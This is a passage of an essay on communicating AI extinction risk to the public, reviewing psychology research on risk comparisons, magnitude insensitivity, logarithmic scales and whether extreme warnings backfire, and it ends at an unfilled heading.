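The comparisons calmed people more than they roused them to act. In the nuclear waste story, both the comparison with normal and the chart cut the action score by more than two points. In the radon story, both raised it by about one point, which was not statistically significant. An AI campaigner wants to rouse people to act, and this is one of the few experiments on comparisons that make a risk look larger.

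Blame also had a large effect. The same 1-in-100,000 risk scored 12.6 for threat in the nuclear waste story and 9.8 in the story where nobody was at fault. Participants who read only cancer risks were as ready to act on the nuclear waste as on the radon, although the radon was 4,000 times more dangerous. In this experiment, blame was enough to offset a difference in risk equal to Noetel's factor. Participants spent only a few minutes imagining a house they didn't live in, so their reactions to a real hazard could differ.

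The chart combines several kinds of help, some of which the same researchers had tested separately in earlier experiments on radon and asbestos. An official action level improved people's grasp of the risk, as did advice on what to do at each level and the ladder itself. Showing a test result three-quarters of the way up the ladder instead of a quarter of the way up raised perceived threat about as much as doubling the actual risk. The ladder's designer can therefore make a risk look larger or smaller without changing any of the numbers.

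The designer of a risk ladder for AI would have even more control over how the risk looks. On a ladder running evenly from 0% to 10%, flying and Noetel's 1 in 14,000 would sit at the bottom, too close together to tell apart. On a logarithmic ladder, AI would be more than three steps above flying. People would probably respond very differently to the two ladders, though nobody seems to have compared them.

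In those earlier experiments, people found an explanation clearer and more helpful when it included comparisons with other hazards, but their sense of threat and their plans did not significantly change. A separate study for the EPA's radon guide tested versions with various comparisons and one with none, and found virtually no differences. People responded to comparisons with normal radon levels but mostly not to comparisons with unrelated dangers, which is the kind of comparison "4,000 times riskier than flying" makes.

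### The quarrel over unlike risks

Experts had argued about such comparisons for years before anyone tested them. In 1978 Lord Rothschild recommended them to the British public in a televised address, and an editorial in *Nature* dismissed them as "the kindergarten of risk". Ten years later, Covello and colleagues ranked the kinds of comparison that a plant manager might use, according to how likely residents were to feel that the manager was deciding for them which risks to accept. The table pairs their examples with statements about AI of the same form.

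| Rank | Kinds of comparison | Example from a chemical plant | A statement about AI of the same form |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The same risk at another time, a standard, or another estimate | Emissions are 10% of what the old standard allows | The yearly extinction risk is a million times Russell's limit |
| 2 | Acting against not acting, or one solution against another | The risk is x with new equipment and y without it | A ten-year delay would cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5% |
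| 3 | An average against a peak, or one source against all sources | The plant causes 0.03% of our lung cancer risk | AI accounts for two-thirds of the century's catastrophic risk |
| 4 | Costs, benefits, or another cause of the same harm | Emissions cause far less lung cancer than natural radon | AI is likelier than an asteroid to cause extinction |
| 5 | Unrelated risks | The emissions are less dangerous than your drive here | AI is 4,000 times riskier than flying |

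By this ranking, Russell uses the best kind of comparison and Noetel uses the worst. But Russell's limit is his own proposal, so a sceptical listener may not accept it as a standard. Noetel tries to turn an unrelated risk into a standard with a survey showing that Australians already want AI to be as safe as flying.

The ranking was based on experience, not experiments. Roth, Morgan and colleagues (1990) tested it in *What Do We Know About Making Risk Comparisons?* by asking four diverse groups how acceptable they found 14 statements that Covello and colleagues had written as examples. The groups' judgments did not correlate with the ranking, and people even rated the comparison of unrelated risks fairly well.

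Slovic and Covello, who had helped write the ranking, replied with Nancy Kraus in *What Should We Know about Making Risk Comparisons?* (1990). They objected that Roth and colleagues had used a single, calm scenario, in which people advised a plant manager who faced a concerned but not hostile town. They expected unrelated comparisons to do worse as a dispute became more heated. They also pointed out that the statement about unrelated risks was explicitly offered only to put the risk in context, with no claim that residents should accept it.

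Branden Johnson tested both objections in *Are Some Risk Comparisons More Effective Under Conflict?* (2003) and found little support for either. More than 200 New Jersey residents rated the same statements in the original scenario and in one with local risks, open conflict and an unfamiliar manager. The ranking did not match their ratings in either scenario, and their preferences varied so widely that no single ranking could have. More than half of all the ratings were positive.

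The following year, in *Risk Comparisons, Conflict, and Risk Acceptability Claims* (2004), Johnson added the sentence "So our factory's risks should be acceptable to you" to each comparison. The addition did not lower the 303 residents' ratings of the comparisons or change whether they thought the manager was trying to persuade them. It may have done some harm in a heated dispute, however, since people who read it there found the factory's risk less acceptable than people in the calm scenario did.

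In the same study, people liked the comparisons, but reading them did not significantly lower their estimates of the factory's risk. The dispute had been about which comparisons annoy people, but a comparison can avoid annoying them without changing their judgment.

Sandman later conceded that research had not supported all of the manual's "seat-of-the-pants conclusions". He stands by its advice on the worst comparisons, which he thinks fail because they compare a risk that outrages people with one that doesn't. The homeowners' reaction to nuclear waste fits his view that outrage matters, but the rating studies give little support to his warning against such comparisons.

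### Jurors who changed their minds, and changed back

To show how fragile risk comparisons can be, Slovic and colleagues ran a mock trial with 117 people recruited through a newspaper advertisement. A company was accused of exposing a school to unreasonable risk from asbestos. All the jurors learned that attending the school for three years raised a student's lifetime risk of death by 0.23 in a million. Some also saw a table of other lifetime risks, such as 11 in a million from eating peanut butter and 88,000 in a million from smoking, and heard the company's expert explain that the asbestos was a far smaller danger. A third group received the same table and testimony but also heard an expert for the school attack the comparison.

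| What the jurors saw | Jurors | Average risk rating (1 to 7) | Found the company guilty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The 0.23-in-a-million risk alone | 30 | 3.53 | 54% |
| The risk and the comparison table | 27 | 2.48 | 30% |
| The risk, the table and the attack on it | 60 | 3.53 | 52% |

Jurors who saw only the number rated a risk of less than one in four million as roughly moderate. The table lowered both the risk rating and the share of guilty verdicts, but one page of criticism eliminated both effects. When the jurors who had seen only the number later saw the table, 21 of the 30 lowered their risk rating, but only two changed their verdict from guilty to not guilty.

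Groups of about 30 give rough estimates, and Johnson found much weaker effects when he repeated the trial for *Stability and Inoculation of Risk Comparisons' Effects Under Conflict* (2002). The table still lowered the ratings and the attack still raised them, but each shifted only a minority of judgments. People's prior beliefs, such as how likely cancer is after contact with a carcinogen, mattered more than either. In another version, the company's expert answered the likely criticisms in advance, and these jurors seemed less inclined to change their minds when they later read the attack.

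In a variant with 309 people, *Varying Risk Comparison Elements* (Johnson, 2004) reports that concern about asbestos and general beliefs about cancer explained 33% of the variation in reactions. Adding the design of the comparison, along with age, income and other personal details, raised that only to 36%. If AI is similar, listeners' existing views of the technology will matter far more than whether a campaigner compares its risk with flying, nuclear power or asteroids.

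### Risks people choose and risks others impose

The objection that jurors found so convincing came from the school's expert, who testified that accepting one risk does not oblige anyone to accept a smaller one. He argued that people accept a risk for its benefits, so even a tiny risk is unacceptable if it brings no benefit or if a safer alternative exists. He added that smokers and peanut-butter eaters choose their risks but the children did not, and that risks imposed on children call for much stricter standards.

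The chemical manual gives the same warning. In its example, a manager tells a public meeting that the factory's emissions are less dangerous than driving to the meeting or smoking a cigarette during the break. Residents are insulted because they hear that driving or smoking takes away their right to object to the factory. They control their own driving and know its dangers, but they didn't ask for the emissions and can't stop them.

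Official limits reflect some of these distinctions. In the radiation experiment, a radon level of 8 picocuries per litre meant a lifetime lung cancer risk of 40 in 1,000. If the risk is proportional to the level, the EPA's action level of 4 picocuries means about 20 in 1,000, or roughly 1 in 3,500 a year over 70 years. That is almost three times the yearly risk of death that the British nuclear regulator calls unacceptable for the public, although not every lung cancer is fatal. Radon comes out of the ground, and the EPA's level depends largely on what householders can feasibly fix. Someone could make AI look safe by comparing it with the radon level, or dangerous by comparing it with flying.

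The difference between chosen and imposed risks probably helps the AI campaigner. When the factory manager compares a small imposed risk with a larger chosen one, residents can object that they did not choose the factory's risk. Noetel compares a large imposed risk with a smaller chosen one. Passengers decide whether to board a plane, but nobody can opt out of a world with superintelligent AI, which gives people a further reason to want AI to be safer than flying.

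An AI company could still argue, as the expert did, that passengers accept the risk of flying because they want to get somewhere, and that AI may bring benefits that a comparison of death rates leaves out. Up to half of the Australians in Noetel's own survey were open to accepting risk in exchange for benefits.

### "X times riskier than flying"

For AI, the comparison would most likely help by giving people a way to interpret an unfamiliar number. Someone who learns that AI poses a yearly risk of 1 in 14,000 may not know whether that is high, just as the jurors did not know what to make of 0.23 in a million. Being told that AI is "far more dangerous than flying" gives them a starting point. This is an inference from evidence on radiation and asbestos, and the radon experiments suggest that flying may be a weaker reference point than a limit for AI itself.

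Whether the size of the multiple matters is less certain. The homeowners read that their radiation was either 20 times normal, which is easy to classify as serious, or 200 times below normal, which is easy to classify as trivial. The researchers did not vary the multiple within a story, so the experiment can't show whether "200 times normal" would have caused more alarm than "20 times". If people mainly take in whether a risk is above or below the accepted level, "AI is thousands of times riskier than flying" may persuade no more than "AI falls far short of the safety we expect from airlines". People's weak response to very large quantities also suggests this.

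Dropping X would also remove the part of the claim that is hardest to defend. *Implications of excessive precision for risk comparisons* (2006) reviews five well-known risk comparisons from the previous four decades. Critics had challenged all five, and each implied a more precise understanding of the risks than its sources justified. A critic of "4,000 times" can point out that a different assumption makes it 1,500 or 15,000, but "far short of airline safety" holds at all three values.

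A campaigner who wants to keep the number could answer the critics first, as the company's expert did in Johnson's trial. The campaigner would say that the estimate for AI is a judgment, that it could be several times too high or too low, and that AI would still fail the airline standard even if the true figure were a hundred times lower.

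## What happens when the numbers become very large?

If listeners notice only that AI falls short of the airline standard, "30,000 times riskier than flying" will alarm them no more than "4,000 times riskier". Psychologists call this magnitude insensitivity, a weak response to large differences in quantity. They have measured it for public spending, refugee camps and war deaths, so applying it to AI is an inference.

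### Why large numbers blur together

One explanation is that each added unit matters less than the one before. In the nineteenth century, Ernst Weber and Gustav Fechner found that people notice a change in something they sense, such as a light, only when the change is a large enough percentage of what was there already. S. S. Stevens later described many such judgments with a power function:

perceived size = k × (actual size)^β

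Here k is a constant and the exponent β is usually below 1. If β is 0.5, a light four times as intense looks only twice as bright.

Death tolls seem to follow the same pattern. Summers, Slovic and colleagues found an exponent of 0.32 for the perceived size of wars, according to Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1997), in *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*. At that exponent, a war that kills nine times as many people seems about twice as large. (Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues write "about three times", which would need an exponent of 0.5.)

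The psychologist Christopher Olivola, writing for the British Academy, argues that experience makes people less sensitive to additional deaths as the toll grows. People judge a death toll by comparing it with others they have come across, and most deadly events kill few people. An increase from 10 deaths to 1,000 therefore passes most of the disasters someone remembers, while an increase from a million to eight billion passes almost none. Olivola's model also predicts that a medium-sized disaster will shock people more in countries like Britain, where mass deaths are rare.

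Another explanation is that people sort large numbers by name and lose track of how far apart they are. Landy, Silbert and Goldin (2013), in *Estimating Large Numbers*, asked American adults to mark where large numbers belong on a line. On a one-metre line from a thousand to a billion, a million belongs one millimetre from the left end. About half of the participants placed numbers in proportion. Nearly all the others put a million roughly halfway along, then spaced the numbers evenly within each half, as if "thousand", "million" and "billion" were equal steps. This second group was also more optimistic about largely ineffective policies than those who placed numbers in proportion.

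The same mistake could make a minor AI safety measure look like a major one. A 10% chance of extinction amounts to about 800 million expected deaths, so a programme that saved a million expected lives would remove only about one eight-hundredth of the danger. Someone who thinks of a million as halfway to a billion could believe that the programme deals with much of the problem.

According to Nautilus' *How to Understand Extreme Numbers*, these people compare 2 million with 800 million well, because both are "millions", but many treat 980 million and 2 billion as nearly identical. Writing out the zeros doesn't help. A later study, *Categories of Large Numbers in Line Estimation*, found that the number words affected most or all participants. Accurate participants exaggerated the differences within a category, while inaccurate ones pulled their answers toward its middle. An inaccurate listener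 might therefore hear both 4,000 and 30,000 as "some thousands".

Practice with feedback can correct some of these errors, but an audience for an AI warning doesn't get that practice. In *Using analogy to learn about phenomena at scales outside human perception*, students' errors on a number line averaged 12 millimetres for millions and 23 for billions. A class activity with feedback on their answers reduced the billions error to about the level of the millions error, while an activity built around a linear picture made no significant difference.

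### Twenty times the money

The clearest experiments involve public spending, because researchers can change an amount and leave everything else the same. In *Large numbers cause magnitude neglect* (2022), Boyce-Jacino, Peters and colleagues asked 392 Americans to rate, from 0 to 100, how well a COVID-19 relief measure would address the economic damage. Each participant read about one measure, much as a listener hears one multiplier. The measure was either a national package of $100 billion or $2 trillion, or a payment of $1,200 or $24,000 to each taxpayer. The larger amount was 20 times the smaller in both cases, but it raised the average rating by about 36 points for the individual payment and only about 10 for the national package.

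If people responded to the logarithm of an amount, equal ratios would have produced equal changes in their responses. Boyce-Jacino and colleagues therefore conclude that the response to very large numbers is even flatter than a logarithm. This experiment alone may not justify that conclusion, because people know what $24,000 would do for a household but few can picture what $2 trillion would do for an economy.

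A thousandfold difference can also go unnoticed. *Too Big to Comprehend* (Saiewitz and Piercey, 2019) found that support for a proposed government programme did not depend on whether it cost $718 million or $718 billion. Both costs have the same digits, so a reader who skips over "million" or "billion" sees no difference.

### Numbing to lives

Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues called a related effect psychophysical numbing. Saving a fixed number of lives seems less valuable when more lives are at risk. They wrote during the Rwandan refugee crisis, and two of their three studies were about refugees in neighbouring Zaire who needed clean water.

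In one study, 54 students compared aid programmes with projects on roads and jobs. Each aid programme would save 4,500 refugees in a camp of either 11,000 or 250,000. The students slightly preferred the small-camp programme to the road and jobs projects, but slightly preferred those projects to the large-camp programme. When asked directly, 44% said it was better to save lives in the smaller camp, although nearly all of them knew that the number saved was the same.

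In another study, 162 students rated, on a scale from 0 to 8, the benefit of sending a water-purification plane that would keep about 1,500 people alive each day. The average rating was 6.5 for small camps and 4.5 for large ones. Students chose to send the plane to small camps 93% of the time and to large camps 59% of the time. These figures exclude the 17% who believed that the plane would save substantially more lives in the small camps.

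In the third study, 165 students stated how many lives a treatment would have to save to deserve $10 million. About two-thirds required it to save more lives if the disease was deadlier. Their median answer was 9,000 lives for a disease that killed 15,000 people a year, and 100,000 lives for one that killed 290,000. The same students then ranked three treatments side by side, with the number of lives saved stated for each, and most ranked the one that saved the most people first.

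*Numbing or sensitization* (Ziano, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) repeated the two refugee studies with 4,799 people in the United States and Britain. Both repeats of the water-plane study found numbing, one about as strong as in the original and the other less than half as strong. All three repeats of the other study found the opposite, with people preferring to save lives in the larger camp.

The wording of the water-plane study may have encouraged numbing. Students read that the plane would raise the share of need met from 5% to 50% in a small camp but from 5% to 7% in a large one, which made the small camp's advantage explicit. The studies that failed to replicate the result put less emphasis on proportions. People therefore seem to value lives by proportion when the proportion is easy to see, and may do the opposite when it isn't. *Proportion dominance in valuing lives* links the preference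 for proportions to lower numeracy and less careful thought in cases where following that preference saves fewer lives.

People's feelings also don't grow in proportion to the numbers. People expect to be sadder after reading about 10,000 deaths than after reading about five, but an experiment by Dunn and Ashton-James found that they aren't, according to Nautilus' *The Death of Hundreds Is Just a Statistic* (2015). *Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation* reviews evidence that compassion levels off quickly as the number of victims grows, and sometimes falls.

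### What this predicts for AI

The table applies the two explanations to three comparisons. The power-function column uses the exponent for war deaths, 0.32, which may not apply to multipliers or to deaths that have not happened.

| Comparison | Actual ratio | Perceived ratio, power function | Perceived ratio, logarithm | If people sort by number word |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "4,000 times" and "30,000 times" | 7.5 | 1.9 | 1.2 | Both are "thousands" |
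| "4,000 times" and "a million times" | 250 | 5.9 | 1.7 | One step apart |
| A million deaths and eight billion deaths | 8,000 | 18 | 1.7 | One step apart |

All three accounts predict that listeners will react to "30,000 times" about as they do to "4,000 times". The spending experiment is more encouraging, because participants responded strongly to the difference between $1,200 and $24,000, numbers about as large as these multipliers. But amounts of money are easier to judge than multipliers, so the response to multipliers is probably weaker.

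Listeners are likely to notice the difference between "4,000 times" and "a million times", if only because the words differ, but they would have little idea how much larger the second is. Quoting the largest defensible multiplier therefore seems unwise for a campaigner, since the larger number adds little alarm and still has to be defended.

The power function predicts that the extinction of eight billion people would seem 18 times as bad as one million deaths, although it would kill 8,000 times as many people. In the reconstruction of Noetel's figure above, about 70% of the expected deaths came from a 0.4% chance of extinction and the rest from a 1.6% chance that a tenth of humanity dies. At an exponent of 0.32, killing ten times as many people seems only about twice as bad, so the extinction risk would account for about a third of the perceived danger. A listener who reacts this way will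 care much more about how likely a disaster is than about whether anyone survives it.

However, extinction would not only kill more people than a smaller catastrophe but also prevent all future generations. People who hear the word "extinction" may react to that, and a curve fitted to war deaths can't predict how strongly.

Numbing also matters for how campaigners describe solutions. If the risk of extinction is 10%, the 0.1-percentage-point cut in Gowers' example removes only a hundredth of it, while the ten-year delay in Noetel's survey removes nine-tenths of the risk of catastrophe. If people value lives by proportion, the survey's wording probably helped the delay win such broad support.

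### Making the number smaller

Boyce-Jacino and colleagues tested a simple remedy, dividing large numbers to make them small. In their second experiment, 401 people saw the costs of eight government programmes for three seconds each, then ranked the programmes by cost from memory, with a $5 bonus for a perfect ranking. Some saw national costs, such as $3 billion, and others saw the same costs per person, such as $10. Of the 28 possible pairs of programmes, people who saw national costs put 17.9 in the right order on average, and those who saw costs per person put 19.2. Guessing would get 14 right on average.

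Costs per person are both small and familiar, so the researchers repeated the experiment with an unfamiliar unit, the "capitol dome". One dome equalled $20 million, the estimated cost of the materials in the US Capitol's dome, and the programmes cost between 1 and 750 domes. People who saw costs in domes got 19.9 pairs right, against 18.3 for national costs, so smaller numbers helped even when the unit was unfamiliar. In the last experiment, people chose which of two programmes to fund, and some of the pairs were equally effective. They chose the cheaper programme 69% of the time when they saw costs per person and 63% of the time when they saw national costs.

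These gains are reliable but modest, and the method doesn't transfer well to AI. Dividing a national budget by the population turns billions into dollars, but dividing Noetel's expected deaths the same way gives a risk of 1 in 14,000 per person, which replaces a number too large to grasp with a probability too small to grasp. Scaling the deaths to a city would be better. In a city of a million people, 600,000 deaths a year worldwide would mean about 73, and 4.5 million, the figure behind "30,000 times", would mean about 550.

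A multiplier also rescales an estimate. "4,000 times" counts AI deaths in units of one year's aviation deaths, and the number stays large because that unit is small. The same estimate is only about 70 times the level of risk that the British nuclear regulator considers comfortable. The spending results suggest that people would judge a multiplier of 70 more accurately than one of 4,000.

Small multipliers can move opinion. The wealthiest 10% of Americans hold about three times as much wealth as everyone else put together, so the average person in that group has 27 times as much as the average person outside it. Participants in *How common depictions of wealth distributions can bias people to underestimate inequality* supported redistribution significantly more when they saw the gap described per person. The larger multiplier may not be the only cause, because comparing two average people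 is also easier than comparing two groups of unequal size.

Familiar comparisons can also help people understand large numbers. Barrio, Goldstein and Hofman (2016) asked the public to suggest ways of explaining numbers in *New York Times* articles. The most popular suggestion for the 300 million firearms that Americans own was that this is about one for every person in the country. Hofman told Nautilus that such explanations helped people recall numbers they had read, estimate numbers they had not seen and detect numbers that might have been altered. *Comparing scalable strategies for generating numerical perspectives* (2023) adds that they help with prediction, and notes that even fixed rules for re-expressing a number have helped people understand fuel efficiency and government spending. All these benefits concern understanding, so an accurate comparison could calm a listener as easily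 as alarm one.

The mathematician Steven Strogatz shows the gap between a million and a billion by counting in seconds. A million seconds last nearly 12 days, and a billion last almost 32 years. Similarly, reading out one victim's name a second would take nearly 12 days if a million people died and more than 250 years if everyone did. This makes the 8,000-fold difference much easier to grasp than the two totals do.

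### The case for logarithmic scales

A logarithmic scale avoids large numbers by counting factors of ten. *The Improbability Scale* (Ritchie, 2005) proposed one for explaining scientific risks to the public. An event with probability p scores −log₁₀(p), so a certainty scores 0, a 1-in-10 chance scores 1 and a 1-in-a-million chance scores 6. The table lists some of Ritchie's examples beside the AI figures from earlier sections.

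| Event | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Extinction from AI this year, if a 10% risk is spread over ten years | 2.0 |
| Tomorrow being your birthday | 2.6 |
| Dying because of AI this year, on Noetel's figures | 4.1 |
| Being struck by lightning this year | 5.4 |
| Dying on one flight, on Noetel's figures | 7.5 |
| Extinction this year, at Russell's looser limit | 8.0 |
| Winning the Powerball lottery jackpot with the next ticket | 8.1 |

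The score for two independent events both happening is the sum of their scores. Being struck by lightning this year (5.4) and having it happen on your birthday (2.6) together score 8.0, the same as Russell's looser limit. This comparison gives a listener a reasonable feeling for 1 in 100 million. It may be the most useful thing the scale produces, although it works just as well without the scale.

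Ritchie reported no test of the scale with readers, and it may not work for AI. A higher score means a smaller risk, so someone told that AI scores 2 and flying scores 7.5 could easily conclude that flying is more dangerous. Reversing the scale would fix this, but people who don't know that each point is a factor of ten would still think a 5.5-point gap was modest.

Some people put a million halfway between a thousand and a billion on a number line, which is correct on a logarithmic scale, but they space the numbers within each half evenly. They would therefore put 500 million three-quarters of the way along, when it belongs 95% of the way along on a logarithmic line and halfway on an ordinary one. Perceptual Edge's *Linear Versus Logarithmic Thinking about Numbers* argues that people naturally think in proportions, but not in the consistent sequence of proportions that a logarithmic scale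 requires. Landy's unpublished work, as Nautilus describes it, suggests that powers-of-ten notation can confuse people more than words do.

Graphs help readers more than a bare score does, but people had trouble with logarithmic ones too. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Romano and colleagues showed people the same death figures on either an ordinary or a logarithmic graph. Those who saw the logarithmic graph understood the course of the pandemic less well and predicted it less accurately.

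Strogatz doubts that describing a billion as "three orders of magnitude greater" than a million would make the same impression as his comparison with time. If he is right, telling the public that AI is "six orders of magnitude" above the acceptable risk would make less of an impression than saying "a million times". "Orders of magnitude" suits people who use logarithms at work, and a logarithmic scale is the only practical way to show flying, AI and Russell's limit on one chart.

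### Five airliners a day

Noetel's image of five Dreamliners crashing every day follows much of this advice by turning 600,000 deaths a year into a single-digit number of familiar objects. Summers and colleagues also found that giving war deaths per day instead of per war raised the exponent from 0.32 to 0.99, so people responded almost in proportion to the toll. The estimate behind "30,000 times" would be about 37 airliners a day, and most people can tell that 37 daily crashes are far worse than five.

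This result is compatible with Bonner and Newell's finding that a death toll sounds worse when given per year than per day. Bonner and Newell measured how much risk people saw, while Summers and colleagues measured how well people told larger tolls from smaller ones. A daily figure may help people compare two estimates while making each seem less alarming.

The daily figures in the war study described people who had died, whereas Noetel's are averages that don't show the probability, which is what people disagree about. The image of plane crashes also suggests the wrong remedy, because investigators would find the fault after a few crashes and airlines would ground the planes, but nobody would be left to learn from extinction.

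A campaigner could use a small number and still convey the probability. On Noetel's figures, one person's yearly risk from AI equals that of about 2,200 flights, or six a day. To show that everyone shares the same fate, the campaigner could borrow Russell's plane and say that everyone on Earth boards it together six times a day. The expected number of deaths is the same as for the five daily crashes, but this image sounds much less frightening, because people who fly for a living board several planes a day without much worry. Much of the alarm in Noetel's image therefore comes from presenting the crashes as certain.

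## When do extreme claims make people distrust the speaker?

A campaigner who replaces "4,000 times" with "a million times" will barely increase the audience's alarm, because people have trouble telling very large numbers apart, and may lose some of their trust. Psychologists have studied this risk since the 1950s by varying message discrepancy, the distance between a speaker's claim and what the audience already believes. Early experiments covered topics such as sleep and campus rules, and later ones covered climate change, political facts and official statistics. Any conclusion about AI drawn from these experiments is an inference, although a few surveys have covered AI directly.

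### How far is too far?

Someone who hears a claim far from their own view can move toward the speaker or decide that the speaker isn't worth listening to. *The Effect of Disconfirmation and Discrepancy on Attitude Change* (Nemecek, 1985) reviews the early experiments. In 1957 Hovland, Harvey and Sherif found that people changed their minds most when a claim was moderately far from their own view, and very little when it was close or extremely far away. They proposed that each person has a "latitude of acceptance", a range of positions they are willing to consider. But in 1960 Zimbardo found no such limit. The more students believed a close friend disagreed with them, the more they changed their views.

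Aronson, Turner and Carlsmith suggested in 1963 that credibility explains the difference, because people can dismiss a speaker they doubt more easily than one they trust. In their experiments, a moderately credible source persuaded people most with claims that differed moderately from their own views, and less with extreme claims. When the source was highly credible, extreme claims were not significantly less persuasive.

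Bochner and Insko (1966) suspected that nobody had yet tested a claim so extreme that even a credible source would fail to persuade people. They recommended different amounts of sleep per night, from eight hours down to zero, and varied the credibility of the source. According to Nemecek, persuasion by the highly credible source rose in roughly a straight line as the recommendations became more extreme, then dropped sharply at the most extreme one, but the drop did not appear to be statistically significant. The evidence for a turning point is therefore much better for moderately credible speakers, although people often summarise the result as a rise and then a fall for both, with a later turning point for the more credible speaker.

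Listeners also compare a claim with what they expected that speaker to say. Nemecek calls a mismatch of this kind disconfirmation and writes the two distances as:

discrepancy = claim − listener's own view

disconfirmation = claim − claim the listener expected

Suppose a listener puts the risk of extinction from AI at 2% and expects any AI campaigner to say 50%. A campaigner who says 10% may come across as moderate because the figure is 40 points below what the listener expected, even though it is eight points above the listener's own estimate.

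Speakers are usually more persuasive when they take a position people don't expect from them. Walster, Aronson and Abrahams (1966) had a convicted mobster and a prosecutor argue for either more or less power for law enforcement. Each was more persuasive when arguing against his own interest, and the mobster who wanted stronger law enforcement did at least as well as the prosecutor who wanted the same. But when people read statements about Watergate that were wildly out of character for the supposed speaker, they were somewhat less persuaded, perhaps because they doubted that the speaker had really made them.

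Changing a claim changes both its distance from what listeners believe (discrepancy) and its distance from what they expected the speaker to say (disconfirmation), so the sleep experiment can't show which one mattered. Nemecek suspected that only disconfirmation did, but when he tested 183 students, varying each distance while holding the other constant, discrepancy had an effect of its own. An AI warning can therefore fail because it is too far from what people believe, even if it is exactly what they expected from that speaker. Listeners also disagree about a speaker's interests. For example, some took Hubinger's warning for fear marketing by his own company.

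The sleep curve is hard to apply to AI because people's existing beliefs about AI risk are hard to measure. Hours of sleep have an obvious scale, but the Forecasting Research Institute's graduates gave such different answers in the two formats that a claim of 10% would be moderately far from one answer and extremely far from the other.

Everyone also knows from experience that sleeping zero hours a night is bad advice, but nobody has comparable experience of superintelligent AI, so listeners depend more on their opinion of the speaker. A multiplier increases that dependence because listeners may not know the accepted level of risk it multiplies.

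### Frightening people about the climate

Extreme claims about danger are also frightening. In *Opinion Change as a Function of Stress and Communicator Credibility*, Sigall and Helmreich recount that Janis and Feshbach (1953) found that persuasion increased up to a moderate level of fear and then declined. Leventhal and his associates generally found otherwise in the 1960s. Sigall and Helmreich's experiment complicates the idea that frightened people distrust the speaker. The speaker's credibility affected opinions under low stress but made no significant difference under high stress.

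Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer's *Apocalypse Soon?* (2011) is the best-known evidence that dire warnings can backfire. They argued that dire news about global warming threatens people's belief that the world is just, orderly and stable, and that some people protect this belief by denying the warming. Their first experiment involved 97 Berkeley undergraduates, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows*. In the second, described in Scientific American's *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism*, 45 online participants in 15 American cities first unscrambled sentences meant to influence how just the world seemed to them.

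The 2011 studies found a narrower pattern than the headlines suggest. Among people who strongly believed in a just world, a dire message without solutions increased scepticism about climate change, while an equally dire message with solutions reduced it. People with a weak belief in a just world did not show this pattern. In *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change*, Willer, Abeles and colleagues (2021), including Feinberg, said the original studies were too small to give a reliable answer. They proposed replications with 6,860 people, about 48 times as many as in the two original experiments together. The 2011 result is a plausible hypothesis, but it is weak evidence that dire warnings backfire.

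If the hypothesis is right, campaigners should present a remedy along with the danger. "A million times too dangerous" describes only a danger, whereas Noetel's survey gives the amount of risk that a ten-year delay would remove.

In a much larger experiment, a gloomy message succeeded on some measures and failed on others. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 ways of encouraging climate action on 59,440 people in 63 countries. One used "doom and gloom" messages about the consequences of climate change to stir up negative emotions, while a control group read a passage of literature. Participants then rated their belief in climate change and their support for climate policies, and said whether they would share a climate fact on social media. Finally, they could do up to eight pages of a tedious number-searching task, and the researchers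 paid for a real tree for each page completed.

The gloomy messages raised willingness to share by 12.1%, more than any other approach, and they also raised it among people who doubted climate change. But people who read them completed fewer pages of the tree-planting task. The messages also reduced support for climate policies among people whose initial belief in climate change was low to moderate (up to 65 on a 100-point scale). These people were a minority, since average belief was about 86.

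The effect on tree-planting is hard to interpret. The approaches that reduced it also took the longest, so participants may have run out of patience. But the researchers still found some negative effects after adjusting for time, and they suggest that a vivid account of the danger may have made planting a few trees feel futile. The fall in policy support among doubters is more worrying for AI campaigners, who need support from people who aren't yet convinced.

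A campaigner who judged messages by how widely they spread would have chosen the gloomy one. The 110 million views of Coxon's resignation post also measure only spread, so they don't show whether undecided readers became more willing to support regulation. The Stanford Daily's *Collective climate action is driven by positive messaging, Stanford research finds* (2026) reports that positive messaging drove collective action in a separate American test of 17 climate messages on 31,324 people. Vlasceanu and colleagues did not measure trust in the speaker, so the doubters may have rejected the policies without trusting the speaker any less.

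### Smaller effects and reversed effects

The drop in policy support among doubters was a real backfire, but such reversals are much rarer than people once thought. Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler did much to popularise the idea in 2010, when they found that correcting a false claim about weapons of mass destruction in Iraq could strengthen belief in it. Wood and Porter later ran 36 versions of that experiment on a range of issues and found a backfire in only one, according to Guess and Coppock. In the title of a later article, cited in Nyhan (2024), Nyhan himself wrote that the effect "does not explain the durability of political misperceptions".

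*Searching for the Backfire Effect* (Swire-Thompson, DeGutis and Lazer, 2020) reviews research on corrections and suggests that unreliable measures and participants' guesses about a study's aim may explain some reports of backfire. Most of the studies that found backfire relied on a single question, and in one line of research on how people update their memories, nearly all participants had worked out the aim.

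Guess and Coppock's experiments show how a weak effect can be mistaken for a reversed one. In one, 683 people with firm views on capital punishment read two invented research reports on whether it deters crime. The researchers estimated that reading two reports in favour instead of two against would raise support for the death penalty by 0.68 of a point on a seven-point scale among its supporters. Among opponents, the estimate was only 0.22, and too imprecise to rule out no change. The opponents' estimated shift was small, but it was in the direction of the evidence. On whether the death penalty deters crime, both groups moved by about a full point.

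Across their three experiments, which also covered gun control and the minimum wage, 23 of 24 estimates were in the direction of the evidence. This doesn't prove that nobody moved the other way, because researchers can't observe the same person both with and without a message. They compare group averages instead, and an average can move toward the evidence even if a few people moved away from it. An experiment can therefore detect backfire but can't rule it out for every person.

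These experiments used fairly ordinary evidence. A claim of near-certain extinction is further from most people's views, so the discrepancy studies may be a better guide to its effect. Even in those studies, extreme claims did not generally push people toward the opposite view, though they persuaded people less or not at all.

Suppose a control group's average estimate of the risk of extinction from AI is 2%. The average is 4% among people who hear a speaker put the risk at 10%, and 2.5% among people who hear another speaker put it at 99%. The 99% claim still raised estimates, so it didn't backfire, but it had only a quarter of the effect of the 10% claim. If it also made listeners trust the speaker less, that speaker's next warning will be less persuasive.

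### Do numbers make a speaker more credible?

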